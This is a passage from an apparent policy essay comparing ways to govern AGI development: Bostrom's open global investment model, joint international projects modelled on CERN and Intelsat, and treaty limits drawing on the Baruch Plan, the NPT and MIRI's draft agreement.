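Foreign states own some of Anthropic too. Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC, has invested more than $4.5 billion and holds about 1 per cent (The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*, 2026). The stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price, and GIC plans to keep it (Chong, *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut*). Qatari and Canadian institutions joined an earlier funding round (AsianInvestor, *GIC, QIA and OTTP back Anthropic's $13bn fundraising*). Bostrom's limit is far from being reached, since 20 per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $300 billion. Anthropic's listing spread profits much more than control, because the founders hold half the votes and GIC's 1 per cent stake probably carries only about half a per cent.

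### Comparison with nationalisation

Bostrom argues that OGI would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for the world's wealth. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stocks, because financial assets are distributed more unequally than wealth as a whole. He calculates 0.96 for a US-nationalised project, even if every American has an equal stake.

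The 0.96 is a Gini coefficient, which equals 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the Lorenz curve. This curve plots the cumulative share of ownership, with the world's people ordered from the smallest stake to the largest. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. Under nationalisation the other 95.8 per cent own nothing, so the curve stays at zero and then rises in a straight line to 1 over the last 4.2 per cent. The area under it is a triangle, so B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021 and the Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.042 = 0.958.

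The gap between 0.92 and 0.96 would close if the US project shared just 4 to 6 per cent of its gains equally among everyone on Earth. Bostrom expects taxes to widen the gap in OGI's favour, because many governments would tax their own residents' dividends and spend the money on services. But he acknowledges that taxes on a company's profits go mainly to the country where it is incorporated.

The comparison also uses figures for stock ownership, although Bostrom draws a conclusion about influence as well as money. If a handful of founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the other votes are as unequal as the world's stocks, the Gini coefficient for votes is 0.95 to 0.96, about the same as under nationalisation. In the 80/15/5 example, it is over 0.99 if a few people own class C. OGI does better than nationalisation on influence only if it spreads the votes widely. Nationalisation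 may not do well either, since Americans might have little real say in a secret government project.

People who cannot afford shares have the strongest grounds for complaint. A poor American would have a stake in a national project but might have none in AGI Corp, while a poor Malawian might have none in either. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives would probably give people in poor countries even less, and that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. At the offer price, buying one per cent of Anthropic for the world's poorest billion people would have cost about $15 per person. But someone has to pay that before the price rises, and the model does not require anyone to do so.

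Bostrom considers whether wide ownership would matter if superintelligence made its owners extremely rich. An owner with 1,000 galaxies who donated 0.1 per cent could give every living person about ten solar systems. He answers that people also care about their position relative to others, and that a visible shareholding today reassures them more than the hope of a gift.

Another reader objected to the windfall for founders and early investors. He had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to existential risk, and he thought OGI would legitimise the rewards of people who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that the economy rarely ties rewards to existential risk, and he argued for a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. He would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10 per cent on gains above $1 trillion,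 as long as the rate did not approach 100 per cent. Such a tax would reduce the founders' wealth without taking away their votes.

### Protection from the host government

One of Bostrom's three motives for OGI is to rely on property law, which is old and well tested. He thinks the United States protects property better than it keeps promises to other states. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later statute. Shareholders, however, including foreign ones, can sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property.

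Foreign owners could still lose their shares. Bostrom mentions emergency laws that the US government has used to freeze or seize foreign assets. Compensation also protects the value of a share better than the influence that comes with it. If the government took over AGI Corp shortly before its main breakthrough and paid the market price, a foreign state that had invested to get a say in superintelligence would receive cash but lose that influence.

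Bostrom therefore proposes several layers of protection. Leaders could promise not to nationalise AGI companies or tax them punitively, preferably in laws and treaties. A company could put intellectual property and data centres in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything. Influential shareholders would have their own reasons to resist a takeover. Foreign states might even have a technical veto. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key for sending regular messages to American data centres. The data centres would run only while at least four countries kept sending messages, so it would take six countries to stop them.

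The technical veto is the least convincing of these, because a host that controls the buildings might find a way to disable it, and hackers might use the mechanism for sabotage. Spreading model weights across several countries would also give thieves more places to steal them from. Bostrom accepts that security would limit how far a company could disperse its assets.

In 2026 the US government showed how much pressure it could put on a company without seizing it. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Commerce Department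 later lifted the restrictions. In August a federal court ruled that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation, according to a list of events in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investment guide. If that is correct, the courts protected the company, but it took them about six months.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could provoke a political backlash or disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Investors who wanted a return bought $81.3 billion of shares despite this risk, but a rival government that wanted influence would probably need stronger assurances.

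### A stake for rivals

Bostrom's second motive is to give powerful people at home and rival states abroad a reason to want the project to succeed, which would lower what the 2013 race model calls enmity. The earlier example based on RAND's two-country model suggests how large the shareholdings would have to be. In that example, restraint became stable if the winner gave the loser 17 of the 100 units at stake. The two countries would get the same effect by each owning 17 per cent of the other's AGI company, which is within Bostrom's 20 per cent limit. If only one country owned shares in the other's company, it would need just over a third.

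These figures assume that the whole prize is money. If half of it is military or political power, which pays no dividends, each country would need to own more than a third of the other's company, even with mutual holdings.

American security law makes stakes of that size unlikely. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can stop foreigners from taking control of a company and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. It can also cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Bostrom recognises that the purest form of OGI would need special waivers for countries under sanctions or on bad terms with the United States. The main rivals in a race are therefore the least likely to get a meaningful stake. Singapore and Qatar, whose funds invested in Anthropic, are US partners that signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains four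 days before the listing.

A rival might also own shares in a company whose products it could not buy. Bostrom expects a host government to restrict sales of advanced AI for security reasons. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Washington could bar it from serving customers linked to China and that Beijing could respond with its own limits, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). A Chinese fund holding such shares would earn dividends while China depended on an adversary for a vital technology, so Beijing would have good reason to keep building its own.

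Bostrom agrees that rivals would pursue their own projects even if they had invested heavily in the shared one and trusted the United States to respect their property. He argues that they would have even more reason to do so under an American Manhattan project or a privately held company, which would give them neither profits nor votes. Shares might make their own projects smaller or less urgent. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, shares might also lead a rival to slow down and rely on the shared project.

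This is a good argument for preferring OGI to nationalisation, but not for expecting OGI to stop a race. Bostrom would combine OGI with arms control or other assurances where possible. He also acknowledges that China might be more willing to give up its own projects for an intergovernmental one, modelled on CERN or Intelsat, than for an American company. Nothing in 2026 tested whether owning shares would restrain a rival. Singapore invested in Anthropic, but it had no frontier project of its own to slow down.

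### Whether shareholders would accept caution

Under shareholder primacy, directors should put shareholders' interests first. Critics fear that a company run this way would choose speed over safety even if its shareholders lived all over the world. Bostrom replies that American law gives directors considerable freedom to consider more than immediate profit, and gives those of a public benefit corporation even more. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and has to balance its shareholders' interests with the long-term benefit of humanity. Bostrom adds that AGI would affect shareholders in many ways besides their dividends, so they might care more about those other effects than investors usually do.

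This last argument is stronger when many small owners have the votes. Suppose moving faster would earn a company worth $1.5 trillion an extra $100 billion but raise everyone's risk of death by one in a thousand. A founder with 2 per cent of the company would gain $2 billion and might accept the risk, while a saver with $150 of shares would gain $10 and should refuse. But savers often own shares through funds that vote for them. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

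On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Because the founders hold a majority, other shareholders can neither stop them from keeping this promise nor make them keep it. According to thezvi's less reassuring account of the prospectus, Anthropic plans to slow down only if the whole industry does and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI.

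Some readers worried that the people who run an AI company could use it to benefit themselves or take power. Bostrom answers that government officials can abuse their positions as well, and that under OGI both the company and the host government can veto the deployment of a dangerous system, whereas in a nationalised project only the government can. The second veto adds protection only when the two disagree, so it would not help if both wanted to deploy, the company for revenue and the government to beat China.

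Open investment may also speed up the race by giving developers more money for computing. One reader suggested that governments buy only existing shares on the stock market, so that the money goes to the previous owners, not the company. This reduces the problem, but heavy demand could still raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

### An arrangement for the years before superintelligence

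The third motive is feasibility, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly favourable. Anthropic's stock-market listing raised more money than any before it, without a treaty or taxpayer funding. But listing was the easy part, because it suited the founders and early investors. Other parts of OGI require powerful people to give something up. Founders would have to share their votes. Washington would have to renounce nationalisation and let rivals buy substantial stakes, and its treatment of Anthropic that year was not a step in that direction.

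Bostrom intends OGI mainly for the period before full superintelligence. After that, leaders may have superintelligent advisers to guide further reforms. He does not propose it for people who want to stop AGI altogether, since they would need a different kind of arrangement.

A temporary system can be hard to end, however. The owners of AGI Corp might by then control the most powerful company in history, and they would have the means and the motive to block reforms that reduced their power. A charter could lower this risk by converting shares with extra votes into ordinary ones on a fixed date, or once independent evaluators found that the company's systems had reached a specified level of capability. Founders would be more likely to agree to such a clause before the company neared superintelligence than after.

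## Building one joint international project

A government that would not close its AI programme in return for shares in an American company might close it in return for helping to own and run a joint project. Proposals for such a project range from a small group of American allies to a global agency.

### Why states might pool development

A joint project can reduce the number of teams in the race, but only if its members give up their own programmes. In the 2013 race model, with μ = 1, full enmity and no team knowing anyone's capability, merging five teams into two lowers the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent, and merging all five ends the race. If all five teams carried on and their governments set up a sixth, the risk would rise to 83 per cent.

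A project with a long lead could also slow down at a dangerous moment. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that even a pause of a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. Its central claim is that most of the gains from a joint project come from combining at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI with limits that keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

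The author expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than one democracy because each member fears the others and will demand checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is also less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five do is about 0.09 per cent. Relying on the median leader only helps if the nine have similar power. If one country has more than half the votes, its leader is always the median voter.

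Finally, members would share the profits and could set some aside for everyone else, which a national project has no obligation to do.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. They put it in Switzerland to keep it neutral and internationally accessible, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. Member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Scientists from many non-member countries work on its experiments.

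These rules suit particle physics because a rival who reads CERN's papers gains no decisive weapon, but an AGI project that published everything would give outsiders the means to build AGI themselves. The United States would also have little reason to contribute most of the technology in return for one vote among many. CERN is a better model for shared research on AI safety, where wide publication is usually an advantage.

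"CERN for AI" has no settled meaning. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the overlapping and competing descriptions into five concepts. In February 2025, the European Commission compared its plan for four computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips to CERN. The centres were to be open to all companies, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*, but companies that share a computing centre can still race each other. The Commission told Swissinfo that the scheme was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic, so Switzerland, which hosts CERN, risked exclusion.

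### Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran a global satellite communications network. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States had the technology to build a network alone, but a purely American system would have undermined two of its goals, a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. The government also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly network that mainly served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations.

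The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members invested capital and paid for the service. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

Votes depended on use of the system, though Bostrom describes voting power as following both investment and use. The members first estimated use from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share fell as countries joined, but the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent.

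The allies had influence because 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support. For decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

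Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had secured a quick deal by promising to renegotiate it later. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, COMSAT lost its management role after a transition period, and the American vote could not exceed 40 per cent. The agreements also added an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside the bodies with weighted voting. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War removed much of Washington's original motive for supporting it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

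Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology and later accept a smaller share. But the United States did so when partnership served its own strategy, so Intelsat's success does not show that a country would share control against its strategic interests.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's 2026 proposal calls for nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their role in the chip supply chain. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, though Taiwan could join later. China could not be a founder either, because the author presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

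The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development, which Forethought accepts in exchange for a lead long enough to allow pauses. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, a hundred times the European threshold for systemic risk. They would also have to let inspectors verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

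Ownership would determine voting power. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy another 23 per cent in stages, but only countries could vote. The last 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing.

Any country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. The author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so 1 per cent of that run would cost $10 billion, more than most countries could easily spend. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent according to the size of their economies, New Zealand, though a founder, would get about 0.2 per cent and no seat.

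A non-member country would be in good standing if it had verifiably stayed below the training threshold and had not attacked members, for instance by hacking them. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the reserved equity. Half of that equity would go to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If the project made $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, a country of 20 million people would receive about $385 million a year, or $19 a person. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that broke the conditions.

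### A vote on deploying a model

Suppose the project has finished a new model and the United States wants to deploy it. This is a major decision, so it requires two-thirds of the votes. Companies have bought 10% of the equity and non-founding countries have bought 13%. The companies' shares carry no votes. Assume the reserved 10% carries none either, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

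That leaves 80 votes, of which the United States has 52, the other founders 15 and the remaining members 13. Two-thirds of 80 is 53.3, so the United States needs only 1.3 more. If the eight smaller founders have equal stakes of about 1.9, Canada's support alone would be enough.

The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree. The United States would then need support from five of the other eight, and any four of them could block deployment. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement, so the United States and Canada could deploy the model against everyone else's wishes.

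The result also depends on which shares count:

| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the companies' 10 | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| All except the companies' 10 and the reserved 10 | 80 | 65% | 1.3 |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 78% | None |

The last row would apply if companies bought all 23 points on offer and the reserved shares carried no votes. The more equity companies bought, the less the two-thirds rule would restrain the United States. Intelsat avoided this weakness by requiring a fixed number of points on top of the American vote. An AGI treaty could copy that rule or keep the condition about founders.

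Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States has in every row. The other members could not pass anything without it.

### Stopping the leading country from taking over

Votes would give the other partners little control if the United States could seize the project once AGI was built. The United States cut Britain off from atomic technology in 1946 despite a wartime agreement. Bostrom gives the older example of a ratified 1868 treaty in which the United States guaranteed the Sioux Nation exclusive rights to the Black Hills of South Dakota. It seized the land in 1876–77 after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land back. An ally shut out of AGI might also find a refund of its investment inadequate.

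Forethought therefore proposes technical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The author doubts that the US government would accept this. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, offers a milder alternative in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would punish a takeover but might not stop it, because the United States would still have the chips it owned on its own soil.

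The founders would also encrypt the model weights and divide them, so that decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. One method is Shamir's secret sharing. For nine founders and a threshold of six, the designers choose a random polynomial of degree five whose constant term is the secret key, and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to calculate the key, but five give no information about it.

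Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If the project ran its most valuable model in the United States, the US government, as host, might copy the weights while they were decrypted, unless the hardware could keep them hidden even from the people who control the building.

### Bostrom's comparison with open global investment

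In an appendix to his OGI paper, Bostrom compares his model with a "CERN for AGI" and an "Intelsat for AGI". He prefers OGI mainly because it could start sooner and needs less from governments.

| | OGI | CERN for AGI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing company and property law | New treaty organisation | New treaty organisation |
| Funding | Private investors and existing state funds | Massive government funding | Member governments, which expect a return |
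| Role of today's AI companies | They keep their own projects | They may lose out to the public project | They may get contract work |
| Main attraction for other countries | Shares that they can buy now | More equal control | Official status and profits free of US tax |

Intelsat's founders reached the interim agreements only two years after the American law, which is fast for a treaty. They did so by negotiating in a small group, bypassing the United Nations and postponing the hardest questions. Negotiating the definitive agreements and bringing them into force took another four years. A project among nine allies might also reach interim agreements in two years, but one that included China probably could not.

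The AI companies are a further obstacle. The US government could share early satellite technology because it had developed much of it and controlled all the rockets, but private companies own almost all of today's AI chips. Bostrom expects them to prefer their own AGI projects to contracts from an international body, so governments would have to pay them generously or force them to take part.

Security is harder with staff from many countries, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. Bostrom worries that staff could steal code or models that the project had not yet made safe. Limiting the founders to close allies reduces this risk, but four of Forethought's nine founders are outside the Five Eyes. Even Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite programmes because of American export rules.

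The two models have become more alike since Bostrom wrote. He counted private investment as an advantage of OGI, but Forethought's 2026 version also lets companies and individuals invest, although without votes. The choice is now largely between a company that the US government regulates and a treaty body in which the United States has most of the votes. The treaty body would give allies firmer rights over major decisions, provided it kept the condition about founders, but allies would have to wait longer for those rights.

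### Outsiders who keep building

A joint project does not stop anyone else from building AGI. The Soviet Union set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat, and several countries launched national or regional systems. Bostrom doubts that any joint project now feasible would be large enough to gain a commanding lead. He thinks such a project would need a binding agreement in which every capable state gave up its own. States willing to sign that might also accept an OGI company as the sole developer, though he concedes that some might insist on an intergovernmental body.

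Forethought relies on trade to get outside countries to comply. This might work on countries that need access to AI products and have no frontier project. China has its own frontier project and would get poor terms. Even if it bought all 23 points on sale, it would have less than half the United States' voting share and no say as a founder. It would also have to limit its own training runs while a majority-American project built superintelligence. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, when the United States was the only nuclear power.

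A joint project among allies might turn many racing laboratories into two large blocs. That would probably be safer, but only if the allies used their lead to be careful and China did not speed up in response.

### Why AGI is harder to share than satellites

Forethought acknowledges that AGI has far greater economic and military value than satellites. Larger gains could make a deal easier to reach, because even a small share might be worth a fortune. But governments could share a civilian satellite system while their armed forces built separate ones, whereas the same AGI might design weapons, plan military campaigns and run a business.

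The more serious difference is that a country with a lead in AGI might expect that lead to grow. In 1964 American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, so they exchanged later influence for control over the early decisions. The draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" is also an interim arrangement, with final terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If negotiators wait until after AGI to settle those terms, the country that controls most of the project could be much more powerful than when it promised to share. Allies would be safer if the first treaty fixed a date for reducing the American vote and set the new percentage.

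The author has also become more hesitant about joint projects since writing the proposal. According to a footnote in the newsletter version, the author now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, which would also risk concentrating power. In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) sees significant benefits in a single AGI under a global agency, but lists centralised power, security and resistance from companies among ten challenges.

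### A European laboratory in 2026

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg took a step towards shared AI development by launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, with the European Commission's support. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states are preparing a consortium that will pool public computing power and own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and choose projects. Private partners, including the chip designer AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help.

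EFAI resembles CERN more than Intelsat. It aims for open science, but its founders have not yet decided how to license its models. It will work on simulation, new learning methods and models of the physical world. Other states can join. It will start operating in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

The laboratory would be small by frontier standards. The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year. If the processors were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year. Even if the laboratory used all of those operations for one model, the total would be only a seventh of the threshold at which Forethought's members would need permission.

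The summit's aim was to help Europe compete, and EFAI's founders have not asked anyone to stop building elsewhere. President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans could win the AI race, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). A successful laboratory could give Europe more bargaining power in talks about a larger project. Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that broke Boeing's dominance, as one threat that allies could use to win concessions from Washington. But if no such talks followed, the laboratory could become another competitor.

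Governments showed more interest that year in supervising AI developers than in replacing them. In September, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

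## Limiting development by treaty

A treaty that limits AI development requires each state to keep its own laboratories and companies below an agreed threshold. The parties do not need to share a company or a laboratory, but they need a way to adjust the threshold as the technology changes. The closest precedent is the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control.

### The Baruch Plan

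In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would not work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes what the consultants proposed instead. A UN Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium mines, refineries and plants that produced fissile material, the fuel for both reactors and bombs. Only the authority could do work that had military uses. States could run power stations, under licence, on "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that, if the authority collapsed, no state would end up with all of them.

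Ownership by the authority would also have made violations easier to recognise. Any refinery run by anyone else would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to work out what it was for, as they must when states may run their own.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress would accept him, turned the Acheson–Lilienthal report into American policy. He presented his version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It left mining and refining to private companies and added penalties. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that terror had never stopped people from using weapons. He wanted "condign punishments" for violators, according to Time's *international faces to the sun*, and wanted to prevent the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape them.

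The two sides also disagreed about who should give something up first. Baruch wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and end with the United States handing over its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game. He said the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months of the treaty's entry into force.

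In public, Baruch fought mainly over the veto, which Gromyko wanted to keep. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be the threat of war, and Wallace pointed out that the other signatories could act on that threat whether or not the treaty allowed vetoes. But Baruch had stressed the veto so heavily to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

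A compromise would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945, and he opposed foreign inspections. Soviet officials expected Americans to dominate the authority. They also feared that inspectors would locate targets for an attack, and some American generals favoured a preventive strike. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. American support was weak too, because many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. In December 1946 ten members voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which other governments took as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first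 bomb in August 1949.

An AI treaty would face some of the same obstacles. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other side's secrets, and any sequence of steps gives one side an early advantage. However, Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal power would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find in 1946. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons then, and both would have frontier projects to stop.

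AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies develop it and it is already important to the economy. Additional nuclear weapons also add little military value once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody knows of a similar plateau for AI.

### From ownership to inspection

States run their own nuclear reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that they are not diverting material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made these checks compulsory for most of the world. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament and not to pass nuclear weapons on to others. All other parties renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

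This was much less than the planners of 1946 had wanted. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), most people in the 1940s and 1950s saw the spread of weapons to new states and the growth of existing arsenals as closely related problems. The NPT mainly addresses the spread. Washington and Moscow negotiated separately over their own arsenals, for example in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, takes those talks as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on existential issues, although the talks did not fully succeed in reducing the arsenals.

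Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The NPT's wide membership, at 191 parties, supports that conclusion. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. Four exceptions in half a century may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be disastrous for superintelligence if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

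The NPT also restrained newcomers while the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons. An AI treaty on the same pattern would bind countries that have no frontier laboratories and leave the United States and China free to continue development.

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. They suggested that governments or developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, but thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult. Their agency would have a harder job than the IAEA, which checks that states are not building a bomb. It would inspect projects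 that were openly trying to build superintelligence, so it would need a standard for when doing so was safe.

By late 2026 OpenAI was backing a US federal framework and had signed the voluntary White House Accord, which gives international inspectors no power over the company.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has written a treaty that would stop its development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its 15 articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe the treaty's numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

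The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs advance approval and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban begins at a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk and a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's joint project would require permission. It would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

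Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each state would submit a register of these chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, listing their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

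The limit of 16 fits the training thresholds. At half of full speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A small company could therefore do modest experiments without registering, but a banned training run would be impractically slow.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, that allows training across scattered sites, or that improves AI chips. A technical body would classify such research as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

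Any state could join the treaty, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, appoint the head of the technical body and have the power to amend the treaty for all members. Other states could propose amendments, but the council could ignore them. States that stayed out would be presumed ineligible to buy AI chips from members, which would give them a strong reason to join even though they would have almost no say.

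The two leading states would probably accept these terms more readily than Baruch's. Each would have a veto, and both would have to register their chips by the same deadline, so neither would have to reveal its position first. The United States would still give up more, because the agreement would end its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues accept.

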